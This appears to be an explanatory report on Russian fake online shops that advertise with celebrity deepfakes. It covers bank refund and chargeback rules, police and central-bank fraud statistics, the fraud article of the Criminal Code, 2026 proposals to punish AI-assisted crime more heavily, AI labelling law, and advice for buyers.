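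Most of the other signs fit different crimes. Banks look for unusual phone calls or messages in the hours before a transfer, malicious software on the customer's phone, and a change of phone number in the preceding 48 hours. They also look for customers who move more than 200,000 roubles to themselves from another bank through the Faster Payments System and, within 24 hours, pay somebody they haven't paid for six months. These things happen when a caller frightens someone into handing over their savings, but not when someone buys a phone from an advertisement.

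Banks are most likely to catch a payment to a fake shop when it differs from the customer's usual payments in amount, time, device or recipient. But many honest purchases are unusual too. Banks temporarily blocked two to three million accounts and cards in the first weeks of 2026, and www1.ru (2026) reports that some belonged to customers who had repeatedly topped up a marketplace balance or often bought from one seller. Stricter checks would stop more payments to fake shops but would also block more honest customers.

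When a bank finds a sign of fraud, it must stop the payment and tell the customer, who can normally confirm the payment or try again. If the recipient is in the central bank's database, the bank must hold the payment for two days even if the customer confirms it. After that, the customer can still pay.

### When a bank must refund

A bank that lets a transfer through to a recipient in the database without taking these steps must refund the customer, normally within 30 days. Customers also have a strong claim if a thief used their card or account and they told the bank by the day after it notified them of the payment.

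Someone who buys from a fake shop usually fits neither case. The buyer chose the recipient, entered the amount and approved the payment, so the bank followed a genuine instruction. The money is now in someone else's account, often at another bank, and the buyer's bank can't simply take it back. The bank isn't liable just because the buyer was defrauded.

The Bank of Russia's *Review of Authorised Frauds* puts refunds under the database rule at 3.16 million roubles for 2025, less than 0.2% of the 1,731.3 million that banks returned to customers in total. The central bank attributes the low figure to banks' compliance with the rules. This may well be true, but the figure would also be low if the duty covered few of the ways people lose money.

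From 1 March 2027, the law of June 2026 will widen the duty. Banks will have to refund a customer if they break the rules after receiving information from the state anti-fraud system, or if they let a payment through despite information about malicious software on the customer's device. Phone companies will have to compensate some victims of fraudulent calls and text messages. When a customer confirms a suspicious payment, the bank will be able to hold it for six hours even if the recipient isn't in the database.

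These changes will do little for someone who answered an advertisement, because the fraud involved no call, text message or infected phone, and the buyer won't notice anything wrong until long after six hours have passed. Pepeliaev Group points out that the duty to compensate doesn't extend to messaging services, although much fraud takes place there. Refunds will also require a formal decision to open a criminal case. The most useful change may be that victims can report fraud directly to the anti-fraud system through Gosuslugi, the government services portal, since early reports could protect later buyers.

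### Trying to get the money back

Buyers should contact their bank as soon as they suspect fraud, even if the promised month isn't over, because some of the money may still be in the dropper's account. Since 1 October 2025, large banks have had to let customers report fraud in their mobile apps and obtain an electronic statement for the police. A report can also lead to the recipient's details being added to the central bank's database, which may stop the next buyer's payment.

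The police report should include that statement, the order, the advertisement, the shop's address, the recipient's details and all correspondence. Screenshots matter because the shop may disappear. Police normally decide within three days whether to open a criminal case, but can extend the check to 10 and then 30 days. If they open one, investigators can obtain the account holder's name and trace the money, which the buyer cannot do alone.

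A buyer who paid by card should ask the bank for a chargeback at the same time. The bank will want proof of the payment and the promised delivery date, and usually evidence that the buyer asked the seller for the goods or a refund. Visa's and Mastercard's international rules generally allow 120 days from the expected delivery date to dispute a payment for undelivered goods. Payments inside Russia go through the country's National Payment Card System, so the buyer should ask the bank which deadline applies.

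The time a buyer has left to dispute the payment depends on when the deadline starts. With a 120-day deadline, a buyer who waited the promised month and then sat through 45 days of customs excuses would have 45 days left if the deadline ran from the payment, or 75 if it ran from the promised delivery date. A buyer usually can't dispute non-delivery until the promised date has passed, but has no reason to wait for customs after that.

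If the money went to a private account, the buyer can sue the account holder for unjust enrichment, which means keeping money without a legal basis. The general time limit is three years. The buyer doesn't have to prove that the holder planned the fraud, and Russian courts have often ordered droppers to repay money that passed through their accounts. The buyer first needs the holder's name, which usually comes from the criminal case or a court request to the bank. Collecting the money is harder, because a dropper may have kept only a small commission and own little else.

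Some account holders may be willing to pay without a lawsuit. In February 2026 the Bank of Russia (2026) recommended a procedure by which people in its database can refuse money from a fraudulent transfer and have it returned to the victim. When someone applies to leave the database, banks must now ask the payer who complained whether they still consider the transfer fraudulent. An account holder who wants to use banks normally again therefore has a reason to settle with the buyer.

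### How much comes back

Banks returned just over 520 million roubles in the third quarter of 2026, or 7.2% of the stolen money, according to Kommersant's *Банки вернули жертвам мошенников более 520 млн рублей за III квартал* (2026). The central bank called the trend in refunds positive. The share had been 5.8% in the last quarter of 2025, 5.7% in the first quarter of 2026 and 7.0% in the second, so most of the improvement came in the spring. The third-quarter share was still below the 9.9% for 2024 as a whole.

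None of these figures separates out fake shops, and they leave out buyers who never report a loss. If the second-quarter shares applied to the hypothetical shop's 27 million roubles, its buyers would recover about 3.6 million if they had all paid by card, and about 570,000 if they had all used the Faster Payments System. For an order of 45,000 roubles, that averages about 6,000 roubles by card or 950 through the Faster Payments System.

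## What Russian crime figures show about the scale

The October warning gave no number of victims. The closest official figures are the Interior Ministry's count of IT crimes and the Bank of Russia's total for stolen money, neither of which has a separate category for fake shops. In the first nine months of 2026, the number of IT crimes fell by almost a third from a year earlier, while the amount stolen hardly changed.

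### What police registered

Police registered 322,000 IT crimes from January to August 2026, 32% fewer than the 473,000 a year earlier, according to RIA Novosti's *В России две трети IT-преступлений в 2026 году составили мошенничества* (2026). The ministry uses this category for offences that involve information technology or target computer data. About two-thirds of the 322,000 were remote thefts and frauds, which fell to 217,500 from almost 300,000, and more than 29,000 were drug offences. The headline uses "frauds" for the entire two-thirds, but that figure includes thefts that involve no deception, such as payments with a stolen card.

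Thefts and frauds therefore fell by about 27%, while all other IT crimes fell by about 40%. These other crimes account for about 45% of the total decline, so "down by a third" overstates the improvement for people who lose money online. Popov (2026), in *За полгода в РФ зарегистрировано наименьшее с начала СВО число IT-преступлений*, reports a similar gap for the first half of the year, when IT crime fell by 31.9% but thefts and frauds by only 25.6%. Subtracting the first-half figures from those for the longer period suggests that thefts and frauds fell faster in July and August, by roughly a third.

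The ministry's press centre said IT crime fell by 31.5% in the first nine months of the year, according to ComNews' *МВД сообщило о снижении числа IT-преступлений за девять месяцев* (2026). IT crime fell less in Moscow, by 19.5%, while cyber fraud there fell by 25.9%, according to RIA Novosti.

The breakdown in RIA Novosti's report lists serious crimes and drug offences separately but not purchases of goods, so it doesn't show how many cases began with an order from a shop. The count also lags behind this kind of fraud because buyers wait a long time for their goods before complaining. A buyer who ordered in late August might not go to the police until October.

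### What banks reported

The Bank of Russia compiles its theft figures from banks' reports. The table uses the central bank's figures from *Authorised frauds* (2025), *Review of Reporting on Information Security Incidents Related to Funds Transfers*, *Banks prevent theft of ₽3.5 trillion in 2025 Q3* (2025) and later quarterly statistics. It also includes figures that Lenta.ru and Kommersant reported for the third quarter of 2026.

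| Quarter | Thefts | Value, billion roubles | Average theft, roubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 296,600 | 6.9 | 23,300 |
| Q2 2025 | 273,100 | 6.33 | 23,200 |
| Q3 2025 | 460,100 | 8.2 | 17,800 |
| Q4 2025 | 541,200 | 7.94 | 14,700 |
| Q1 2026 | 495,800 | 7.40 | 14,900 |
| Q2 2026 | 458,700 | 7.35 | 16,000 |
| Q3 2026 | 477,400 | 7.25 | 15,200 |

Banks reported 39% more thefts in the first nine months of 2026 than a year earlier, and about 3% more stolen money. Police counted almost a third fewer IT crimes in the same months.

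Much of the rise in the bank figures comes from easier reporting. Some large banks added a fraud button to their apps in the third quarter of 2025, before it became compulsory in October. According to the Bank of Russia, many of the customers who use it lost small sums and had never gone to a bank or the police before. Banks reported about 385,000 more thefts in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2025, and 1.5 billion roubles more in losses. Extra reports averaging only 3,900 roubles each would account for the whole increase in losses, which fits this explanation.

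The third quarters of the two years are easier to compare, because some banks already had the button in the earlier one. From one to the other, the number of thefts rose by 4% and the value fell by 11.3%. The bank data therefore suggest that the amount stolen fell, but by much less than the police figures indicate. Private customers also did not benefit from the latest improvement. Kommersant reports that individuals lost 6.56 billion roubles in the third quarter of 2026, 0.6% more than in the second, while companies' losses fell to below 700 million.

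Banks recorded 29.3 billion roubles in fraudulent transfers nationwide in 2025, according to the Bank of Russia's *Measures to counter cyber fraud* (2026), and the quarterly figures add up to 22 billion for the first nine months of 2026. The true losses are much larger. Vedomosti reports that remote theft cost victims in Moscow alone 33 billion roubles in those nine months, 50% more than the banks' figure for the whole country. Part of the difference is probably cash that victims hand over in person after being persuaded by callers, a practice the Bank of Russia describes, since these losses may not be counted as fraudulent transfers.

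The Bank of Russia sorts thefts by payment route and cyberattacks by type. It therefore counts a reported loss to a fake shop among the 237,000 card thefts or the 129,000 thefts through the Faster Payments System that it lists for the second quarter of 2026.

### Why registered crime fell

The government credits its own measures. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said that about 50 were in force, according to the Moscow City News Agency's *Число онлайн-преступлений сократилось в РФ почти на треть с начала года* (2026). They include self-bans on loans, which stop fraudsters from borrowing in a person's name, and call labelling, which shows people which organisation is calling them. He had already credited anti-fraud measures with a 12% fall in IT crime in 2025 and a 7% fall in the average loss, TASS reports. He also cited a poll in which half of Russians had noticed fewer fraudulent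 calls.

More than 27 million people had set a self-ban, Lenta.ru reports, although 12.4% of them had cancelled it by early October. Fraudsters may also be making fewer attempts, but the evidence is doubtful. Banks stopped 17.5 million transactions as fraudulent in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 38.7 million a year earlier. The blocked transactions were worth 1.89 trillion roubles, about 257 times the sum stolen, so the count may well include many repeated attempts and some honest payments.

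The fall could also come from changes in what police record. If police had become less willing to register crime of any kind, other offences should have fallen just as sharply, but they fell by only about 6%. That figure is calculated from the totals and the shares given by Popov, who said IT crime made up 39.5% of all registered crime in the first half of 2025 and 32.1% a year later. The smaller fall in other crime does not rule out a change that affected IT crime alone.

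Until the end of 2025, the national statistics left out the four partly occupied Ukrainian regions that Russia claims to have annexed. If the 2026 figures include them, the decline in the rest of the country was slightly larger than the national figures show.

Under-reporting is harder to dismiss. Some people who would once have gone to a police station may now just press the button in their banking app. Registered crime would then fall even if fraud did not, and the banks' count would rise, as it has. The same pattern would appear if people were using the apps only to report small thefts that nobody used to report. Neither set of statistics shows how many app users also go to the police, which would help to settle the question.

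Fraud probably did fall, since the stolen sum shrank between the two third quarters. Fake-shop fraud could still have grown, because neither a loan ban nor a call label stops someone from spending their own money after seeing an advertisement. Fraudsters who find telephone calls less profitable might even move to fake shops.

### Where the deepfake figures come from

The ministry's figure of more than 150,000 deepfake services comes from a speech by Danil Filippov, deputy head of its investigative department, at the St Petersburg International Legal Forum on 24 June 2026. Rossiyskaya Gazeta reports that he attributed it to unnamed experts, so it is not a police count. The figure covers online services that can generate deepfakes, whether or not anyone uses them for fraud. Without the experts' definition of a service, it is unclear whether several sites reselling the same model count as one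 service or several.

Filippov also said that fraudsters had used deepfakes to deceive 4,000 people in the first five months of the year. That would be about 3% of the thefts and frauds that police registered in that time. He described the technique as not yet very widespread, and his examples were calls from fake relatives and managers, not advertisements.

Reports agree that there were at least 4,000 victims but disagree about how much they lost. Vesti.ru gives 21 billion roubles, or more than 5 million per victim. About a week later, Stanislav Kuznetsov, deputy chairman of the board at Sberbank, put the losses at just over 2 billion, according to Govorit Moskva. The larger sum is hard to believe because it exceeds the 14.7 billion that banks reported stolen by every method in six months. Cash losses could explain some of the excess, but a missing decimal point is a simpler explanation,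 since 2.1 billion would match Kuznetsov's figure. Both victim counts probably come from the same data, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

Reports also link Kuznetsov to a 26-fold increase, but they differ on what increased. In July, Govorit Moskva applied the figure to the volume of fake videos on the internet since the start of 2025. In September, Regions.ru's *Кибермошенники осваивают дипфейки* (2026) applied it to cases of deepfake fraud over a year and a half. A rise in fake videos does not imply an equal rise in fraud. Alongside the figure, Kuznetsov remarked that fraudsters mostly use deepfakes in targeted attacks, which suggests they use them less in advertisements aimed at everyone.

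VisionLabs, a Russian face-recognition company, counts distinct deepfakes instead of victims. Its chief executive, Dmitry Markov, told Izvestia that it found 84 in 2024, 627 in 2025 and about 900 by September 2026 (*Поймали в нейросети*, 2026). Vesti.ru quotes him as saying that fraudsters reuse each one, which leads to tens of thousands of attacks a year. The 900 could be a running total or a count for 2026 alone. If it is a running total, VisionLabs found about 45 new deepfakes a month in 2025 and 34 a month in 2026, so growth has slowed. If it covers only 2026, the monthly rate has more than doubled. The count isn't limited to shopping or even to fraud, and the recent cases that Izvestia highlights involved fake videos of regional governors.

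The 2.5-fold rise in deepfake fraud is the hardest figure to trace. The payments magazine PLUS attributes it to the Bank of Russia in the summary of *Deepfakes in the criminals' arsenal* (2025), but gives no source document, starting number or definition. The central bank's quarterly statistics have no deepfake category, and its notice on the subject, *Artificial intelligence, cryptocurrencies, and online fraud* (2026), does not include the figure. The notice reports more than 7,000 financial pyramids and other illegal schemes in 2025 and mentions that organisers exploited interest in AI to attract young people. The 2.5-fold figure may come from a speech or an interview, but until someone finds the original source, it is weak evidence of how fast such fraud is growing.

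Fake celebrity advertisements would be difficult to count even if the crime figures had a category for them. A buyer whose phone never arrives complains about the shop and may never learn that the actor in the video was fake. Police would have to ask how the buyer found the shop and then recover an advertisement that has probably disappeared.

### A British count of purchase fraud

UK Finance, the trade association of British banks, does count cases in which people pay in advance for goods or services they never receive, which it calls purchase scams. Its *Annual Fraud Report 2024* lists 156,516 cases in 2023, with losses of £85.9 million. They made up 67% of all cases in which fraudsters tricked customers into making a bank transfer, but 19% of the money lost. The average loss was about £550, compared with £4,900 for other scams of this kind.

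If Russian fraud is similar, fake shops could account for a large share of victims while adding little to the total in roubles. The British proportions may not apply to Russia, where shoppers pay in different ways and banks have different reporting rules. The series leaves out card purchases, includes private sellers, false holiday lets and concert tickets as well as fake shops, and does not record whether a deepfake advertised the goods.

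## Russian law on fraud that uses faked faces and voices

Russian prosecutors can already charge the operators of a fake shop with fraud, whether or not they used a deepfake. Article 159 of the Criminal Code defines fraud as stealing property, or acquiring a right to it, by deception or abuse of trust. Using a deepfake of a celebrity does not in itself increase the sentence, but several proposals from 2026 would change that. The celebrity has a separate claim under civil law, which protects a person's face more clearly than their voice.

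### The fraud article

Paliy (2025), in *Криминологические и уголовно-правовые аспекты дистанционного мошенничества с применением deepfake-технологий и социальной инженерии*, lists Articles 159, 159.3 (electronic means of payment) and 159.6 (computer information) as covering remote fraud. In its 2017 guidance on fraud, the Supreme Court told judges to apply Article 159 to fake online shops. Article 159.6 covers theft by interfering with data or computer systems, whereas a fake shop's customers send the money themselves.

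The maximum sentence depends mainly on the loss and on how the offenders worked together.

| Part of Article 159 | When it applies | Maximum prison term | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic offence | 2 years | Up to 120,000 roubles instead of prison |
| 2 | Significant loss to an individual, or a group acting by prior agreement | 5 years | Up to 300,000 roubles instead of prison |
| 3 | More than 250,000 roubles, or abuse of an official position | 6 years | 100,000 to 500,000 roubles instead of prison |
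| 4 | More than 1 million roubles, an organised group, or a victim who loses their home | 10 years | Up to 1 million roubles on top of prison |

A loss must be at least 5,000 roubles to be significant, and the victim's finances are also taken into account. A buyer's loss of 45,000 roubles on a phone would usually count as significant. A fraud of up to 2,500 roubles is normally only an administrative offence.

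Investigators must also prove that when the sellers took the money, they already intended to keep it without delivering. One missing parcel doesn't prove this, and the customs excuse can make the case look like a civil dispute about a late delivery. The evidence is much stronger if thirty buyers heard the same excuse and received nothing.

### Why small losses are hard to join

Investigators may join cases when they have good grounds to believe that the same person or group is responsible, even if they haven't identified anyone. Courts can add the losses together if the method and circumstances show that the offender intended to steal a large total.

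But first somebody has to notice that the cases are connected. Buyers usually complain to their local police, so complaints about one shop can end up in separate files in dozens of regions, each about a single modest loss. The shop may have changed its name and address between buyers, and the money may have gone to different droppers.

In the example of the invented shop, 600 orders of 45,000 roubles were paid into 54 accounts, so each account received money from about 11 buyers. An investigator who traced all 11 buyers for one account would have a case worth 495,000 roubles, enough for Part 3. A second account would bring the total to 990,000, just short of the threshold for Part 4, so the investigator would need to connect a third. Proof of an organised group would also bring the case under Part 4, whatever the sum, but that requires evidence about the people behind the shop.

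If a court treated the 600 orders as separate offences under Part 2, the combined sentence could not exceed seven and a half years, because Russian law caps it at one and a half times the maximum for the most serious offence. A single joined case under Part 4 carries up to ten years.

### The proposals of 2026

In April 2025, President Vladimir Putin ordered officials to study whether the use of AI in a crime should be an aggravating circumstance, Parlamentskaya Gazeta reports. Aggravating circumstances, listed in Article 63 of the Criminal Code, allow courts to impose heavier sentences for many kinds of crime, but only up to each crime's existing maximum. Legislators can instead add a "qualifying feature" to a particular offence, with its own range of sentences, as they did with the 250,000-rouble threshold for fraud.

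Four proposals were under discussion in 2026, and no report shows that any of them had become law by early December.

| Proposal | Sponsor | What it would punish more heavily | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill No. 1288702-8 | LDPR deputies and two senators | Crimes that use faked recordings or images of people | Introduced on 14 July |
| Investigative Committee draft | Investigative Committee | Crimes that use information technology, including AI | Draft announced on 28 July |
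| Bill reported on 12 August | Not named in Vedomosti's summary | Crimes that use AI and deepfakes | Introduced in the State Duma |
| Ministries' amendments | Interior and Justice ministries, with other agencies | Particular offences when the offender uses AI | In preparation on 25 September |

The July bill comes from deputies of the nationalist party LDPR, led by Leonid Slutsky, and senators Elena Afanasyeva and Vadim Dengin. It would add an aggravating circumstance to Article 63: the use of video, audio, images or other audiovisual material made with AI "or other technical means" of processing information, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta. The material must either imitate words or actions that a real person never said or did, or show a person whose identity is generated. The celebrity advertisements would meet the first condition, and the invented craftspeople whom Which? found in British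 scam videos would meet the second.

Rossiyskaya Gazeta wrote in July that the amendment might apply from September. That was optimistic, because the Duma's term was ending and elections were due that month.

The Investigative Committee, a federal agency separate from the police, wants a much broader rule that would make it an aggravating circumstance to commit a crime "using information and communication technologies, including artificial intelligence technologies", according to BFM.ru's *VPN и нейросети станут отягчающим обстоятельством при совершении преступлений* (2026). The committee cannot introduce bills itself, so someone with that right, such as the government or a deputy, would have to submit the draft to the Duma. Its chairman, Alexander Bastrykin, said the committee was also working with ministries on separate bills against the criminal use of deepfakes.

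Vedomosti says only that the August bill would toughen criminal liability for crimes committed with AI and deepfakes. The bill may overlap with the July one, but its summary in Vedomosti doesn't quote the wording or say which articles would change.

The Interior and Justice ministries chose qualifying features. The examples reported in September were defamation, unlawful access to computer information and malicious software. The list did not include fraud, but it was incomplete.

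### Are these crimes more dangerous?

The July bill's sponsors argue that deepfakes are realistic enough to help offenders deceive people, commit fraud and spread defamation. Anton Tkachev, a senior member of the Duma's information committee, supported the Investigative Committee's draft, according to the military television channel Zvezda's *В Госдуме поддержали идею сделать ИИ отягчающим обстоятельством для преступников* (2026). He compared AI to a gun, which is harmless at a shooting range but makes a crime worse.

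The comparison suits the July bill better. A gun adds a risk of injury to a theft, and Article 63 already lists weapons. A deepfake may bring a fake shop more buyers, but Article 159 already punishes fraud more heavily when the total stolen is larger, if investigators join the cases. That total doesn't reflect the harm to the person whose face the fraudsters used.

The Investigative Committee's wording would cover nearly every fake shop, because these shops take orders through websites or messaging services. A court would therefore have the same reason to increase the sentence whether the operator had used a faked video of a famous actor or only ordinary product photographs.

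Bastrykin defends the draft's breadth, arguing that adding new features to individual articles would never cover every crime and that detailed wording would soon become outdated. He says offenders can use information technology in crimes such as murder, incitement to suicide and sexual offences. According to SecurityLab's *ИИ станет отягчающим фактором* (2026), the rule should apply where the technology is the main means of committing the crime or greatly increases the harm. Merely using a smartphone or the internet should not automatically increase a sentence.

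Duma deputy Alexander Tolmachev similarly said in Life.ru's *Нейросеть подпишет приговор* (2026) that nobody would be punished merely for using AI. But BFM.ru asks what the draft would mean for people who use such technology every day, and the wording it quotes does not include the limits Bastrykin describes. An aggravating circumstance affects only people who commit crimes, but it could mean harsher sentences for offenders whose phone or computer had little to do with the harm, unless the final text requires courts to consider the device's role. The Code already gives judges this kind of discretion over crimes committed while drunk.

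Senator Artem Sheikin broadly supports tougher liability, but he said of the ministries' amendments that offenders should face it only if AI was directly connected with the crime and increased its scale or harm. He also asked how investigators would confirm that the offender had used AI. This is very difficult with compressed advertisements, because detection software performs badly on them. A celebrity can testify that they never recorded the endorsement, which shows that the clip is fake but not how somebody made it. The July bill's reference to "other technical means" would help, because prosecutors might not have to prove that the software was AI.

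The government and the Supreme Court both responded cautiously to the July bill. The government argues that other branches of Russian law do not yet regulate deepfakes, so courts could misapply the term if it first appeared in the Criminal Code. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko based this on the government's comments on similar proposals in July 2024 and August 2025. The objection is weaker against the new wording, which describes the faked material in some detail. Other countries have no common solution to copy either. Vladimir Nikishin of Kutafin Moscow State Law University notes in *Регулирование генеративного ИИ в целях противодействия распространению фейковой информации за рубежом* (2026) that they do not share a definition of a deepfake.

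The Supreme Court pointed out that few criminal cases involve AI. It would rather add deepfakes to particular offences, such as fraud, than to the general list. An LDPR deputy and a senator had already tried this in 2024 with bill No. 718538-8, the subject of Alikhadzhieva's *Перспективы установления уголовной ответственности за совершение преступлений с использованием технологий подмены личности* (2025). Ukraine is considering the same approach. A July 2026 draft law would amend its fraud article to cover fraud committed through information systems or AI, according to the Research Service of the Verkhovna Rada of Ukraine's *Informational Reference on the Draft Law of Ukraine* (2026).

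Making deepfake use an aggravating circumstance could also discourage offenders from repaying their victims. Currently, if an offender compensates victims or actively helps investigators, and no aggravating circumstance applies, the sentence can't exceed two-thirds of the maximum. Under Part 4 of the fraud article, this lowers the maximum from ten years to six years and eight months. The July bill would end this reduction for anyone who used a deepfake, although a judge could still treat repayment as a reason for leniency.

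### Offenders abroad or without a name

Longer sentences have little effect on people whom investigators can't identify or bring to court. Paliy describes groups that work across borders, hide behind proxy servers and run their systems in countries with weak oversight. Imperfect arrangements for extradition and cooperation make these groups hard to prosecute. Russia's relations with many Western countries have made such cooperation harder since 2022, and cooperation with Ukraine has effectively ended.

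In exceptional cases, Russian courts can try someone who is abroad in their absence, but only for serious crimes. These include fraud under Parts 3 and 4 but not Part 2, so joining small cases can also affect whether such a trial is possible. The court still needs a named defendant, and a conviction doesn't bring the person or the money back to Russia.

Research on deterrence also favours catching more offenders over punishing them for longer. In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. If one fake-shop operator in fifty went to prison for five years, the average prison time per operator would be about five weeks. Either doubling the sentence or catching twice as many operators would raise that average to about ten weeks. Nagin's conclusion suggests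 that catching more operators would deter more people, and it would also close more shops.

Droppers are easier to find because their names are on the accounts. But under Russian law, people answer only for what they are personally guilty of. A dropper who sold a bank card and knew nothing about the advertisement should not receive a heavier sentence because it used a deepfake. The proposed rules would therefore apply mainly to organisers and the people who made or knowingly used the clip, who are usually the hardest to catch.

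Legislators elsewhere have proposed longer sentences despite this problem. A US bill from November 2025 would set maximum prison terms of 20 to 30 years and maximum fines of $1 million to $2 million for certain AI-assisted frauds, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *New legislation targets scammers that use AI to deceive* (2025).

### The celebrity's face and voice

Article 152.1 of Russia's Civil Code generally requires a person's consent before anyone publishes or uses their image. Celebrities have less protection when the use serves public debate. But the Supreme Court said in 2015 that even a public figure's consent is necessary if the only purpose is profit, as in an advertisement for a fake shop.

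The article covers photographs, videos and artworks that depict the person. A recognisable deepfake fits the purpose of the rule, although the article does not mention AI. The celebrity can demand the clip's removal, seek a ban on further use and claim compensation for moral harm. A false endorsement may also damage the celebrity's reputation, which Article 152 protects. These claims are difficult to enforce against an unknown fraudster, so a complaint to the platform usually gets the clip removed faster.

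No equivalent article protects the voice. Alyona Andronova, a Russian voice actress, drew attention to the problem in 2023 when she sued Tinkoff Bank over a synthetic voice based on her recordings. In September 2024, legislators introduced a bill that would require consent for the use of a person's voice, including an artificial copy. In a June 2026 article for Parlamentskaya Gazeta, Sheikin was still calling for liability for unlawful digital copies of people, which suggests that the gap remained. A celebrity whose cloned voice appears without their face may have to rely on reputation, general personal rights or rights in the original recording.

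A Duma committee also approved amendments that would ban AI images of people in election campaigning, with an exception for candidates, according to the business magazine Profile. The ban would not protect actors whose faces are used in commercial advertisements.

The US state of Tennessee has gone further with its ELVIS Act, which took effect in July 2024 and added the voice to an existing law on the commercial use of a person's name, photograph and likeness. It covers a simulated voice if listeners can readily identify the person. The act also allows claims against those who distribute software whose main purpose is to produce somebody's likeness or voice without permission. A celebrity could therefore sue the distributor of such software when the fraudster is unknown, but probably not the maker of a general video tool, because that tool's main purpose is lawful.

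### Labels on AI content

Russia's new rule on labelling AI-generated material won't oblige fraudsters to label their videos. On 26 July 2026, Putin signed Law No. 243-FZ on support for AI. People who use a large foundation model to make audio or visual material may choose to add a warning that they used AI, RIA Novosti reports. The user and the model's provider agree on the format. Sites and apps for Russian audiences with more than 500,000 users a day must make it technically possible to add the warning on users' personal pages.

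According to Izvestia, the labelling rule applies from 1 March 2027, and platforms don't have to look for AI content themselves. The law covers only models with at least a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, as the lawyer Dmitry Grigoriadi explains in RuNews24's *Закон об ИИ вступил в силу, но россияне ничего не заметили* (2026). Many programs for faking faces are much smaller. The public file for InSwapper, the face-swapping model mentioned earlier, is about 550 megabytes, so at four bytes per parameter it contains no more than about 140 million parameters.

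On 17 August, Nina Ostanina and three other deputies introduced a bill that would require whoever provides access to a large model to label everything the model creates or alters. The government would set the format, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta. RIA Novosti identifies the sponsors as members of the Communist group. Making the provider responsible is an improvement, because a fraudster who uses a commercial service could not decline to add the label. But the bill amends the same law on large models, so small programs on a private computer would probably remain outside it.

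Two bills from 2025 took a broader approach, according to the law firm KKMP. Bill No. 1069302-8 would require labels on all video created or altered with AI, and No. 1069331-8 would introduce administrative penalties for omitting them. In November 2025, the responsible committee took an early procedural step by deciding to send the labelling bill to the Duma's Council, which arranges the chamber's work. The voluntary rule that Putin signed eight months later was much weaker.

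## How far the ministry's advice protects a buyer

Most of these legal measures take effect only after a buyer has lost money. The ministry's three tips of 27 October apply earlier, while the buyer is looking at the shop. Paying on receipt or through a protected service is by far the strongest, because a seller who sends nothing then doesn't get paid. Checking reviews helps little when a shop opened only a few weeks ago, and resisting pressure helps only if the buyer uses the extra time to investigate.

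### Why the ministry left out the video

The advice that RIA Novosti quotes sensibly does not ask buyers to judge whether the celebrity video is real. People recognise deepfakes little better than by guessing, so a buyer who studied the clip might well think it genuine and trust the shop more than before. Buyers would learn little about the shop even from a correct judgement, because an actor can honestly recommend a bad one.

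Other advisers do ask people to inspect videos. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investor Scams* (2024), a study of investment fraud in Canada, lists jerky movements, strange lighting, patchy skin, odd blinking, poor lip synchronisation and flicker around the edges of the face as warning signs, but many fakes would pass these checks.

The ministry could also have advised buyers to look for the offer on the celebrity's official channels, a check that doesn't depend on spotting visual flaws. It gave that advice in November about impersonators' accounts. The check fails if fraudsters have broken into the real account, as in the scheme the ministry described in June, but it would expose many simpler fakes.

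Telling people to distrust famous faces probably only partly helps. The Ontario Securities Commission, the Canadian province's financial regulator, showed people social media posts promoting an investment during a ten-round trading simulation. The study had 1,465 participants, according to Investment Executive's *Regulatory intervention can reduce finfluencer influence*. Disclosures and advance warnings weakened the posts' influence but did not remove it.

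### Reviews of a new shop

The month's wait makes reviews much less useful. The hypothetical shop described earlier would take 880 orders in the roughly six weeks before its first buyers stopped believing the customs story, so a buyer who found no bad reviews during that time would learn almost nothing.

Finding no reviews is more informative, because a shop with a famous endorser and a huge sale should have been mentioned elsewhere. However, a new honest shop may have no reviews either.

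Independent platforms are harder to manipulate than the shop's own page, but fraudsters can plant reviews there too. They can pay people to post, or open many accounts and have a language model write a different text for each. They can also spread the reviews over several weeks and add a few mild complaints to make them look more natural. Fraudsters who copy a known shop don't need fake reviews, because a search for its name brings up genuine reviews of the real company.

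Dates can expose some of the planted praise. If a shop opened three weeks ago and every order takes a month, no customer can have received an order yet. Vurasko, of Solar, advises buyers to check when the shop's domain was registered, Regions.ru reports. Anyone can do this free through a Whois service, which searches the public records of web addresses. A recent date is a good reason for suspicion. An old date is only weak evidence that a shop is genuine, because fraudsters can take over an abandoned domain. This check doesn't work for shops that exist only on social media, because they have no domain.

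### Payment on delivery and protected payment

Payment on receipt protects buyers even if they have misjudged the video, the reviews and the price. In the earlier example, a shop that spends 10,000 roubles on advertising per order and collects 45,000 in advance makes 35,000. If payment is due only on delivery and the shop sends nothing, it loses the 10,000.

The ministry's wording warns only against *full* prepayment, so it doesn't cover deposits. A shop that asked for a 30% deposit on the same order would collect 13,500 roubles, still more than it had spent on advertising. The ministry was stricter in its warning of 21 October, when, according to Vedomosti, it said that neither full nor partial prepayment guarantees the goods or a refund. RT adds that the ministry described a shop offering neither courier delivery nor collection as doubtful. Such a shop would have no obvious way to take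 payment on receipt.

Paying on delivery does not protect a buyer when the seller sends a fake. The International Trademark Association's *Trend Alert* (2025) describes fraudsters who use cash on delivery to sell fake goods, including consumer electronics, power tools and watches. They buy social media advertisements that lead to simple websites, which offer improbable discounts and often accept only cash on delivery. Some of the sites present this payment method as protection against fraudulent shops. The sites promise about three working days for processing and 20 for delivery, nearly the same wait as in the Russian scheme.

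The buyer then pays a courier, in at least one case in cash only, and has trouble returning the goods. Contact details are often missing or false, and one site gave its telephone number as 123456789. When INTA asked another site's customer service about delivery, it received a link to a second site with the same products but different contact details. INTA could not find out who ran the sites or how the operators collected the cash from the delivery companies. The alert covers parts of Europe and Asia but does not list Russia among the countries affected.

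This fraud can be profitable even if most recipients refuse the parcel. Suppose a fake phone costs the seller 2,000 roubles to buy and deliver, and the seller charges 20,000. Leaving advertising aside, the seller profits if more than one recipient in ten pays.

Opening the parcel before paying would expose a brick or an empty box. A good imitation is harder to recognise, so the buyer would also need to switch the phone on and check its serial number with the manufacturer. If the courier won't let the buyer open the parcel first, payment on delivery protects only against a parcel that never arrives.

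Protected payment through a marketplace is safer because the buyer can test the goods at home before confirming receipt. Fraudsters can get around this protection by offering an extra discount for paying outside the marketplace, or by sending a link to a fake payment service. They can also ask the buyer to confirm receipt early, for example "so that customs will release the order". Buyers should open the marketplace themselves and confirm receipt only once they have the goods.

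### Can people ignore pressure?

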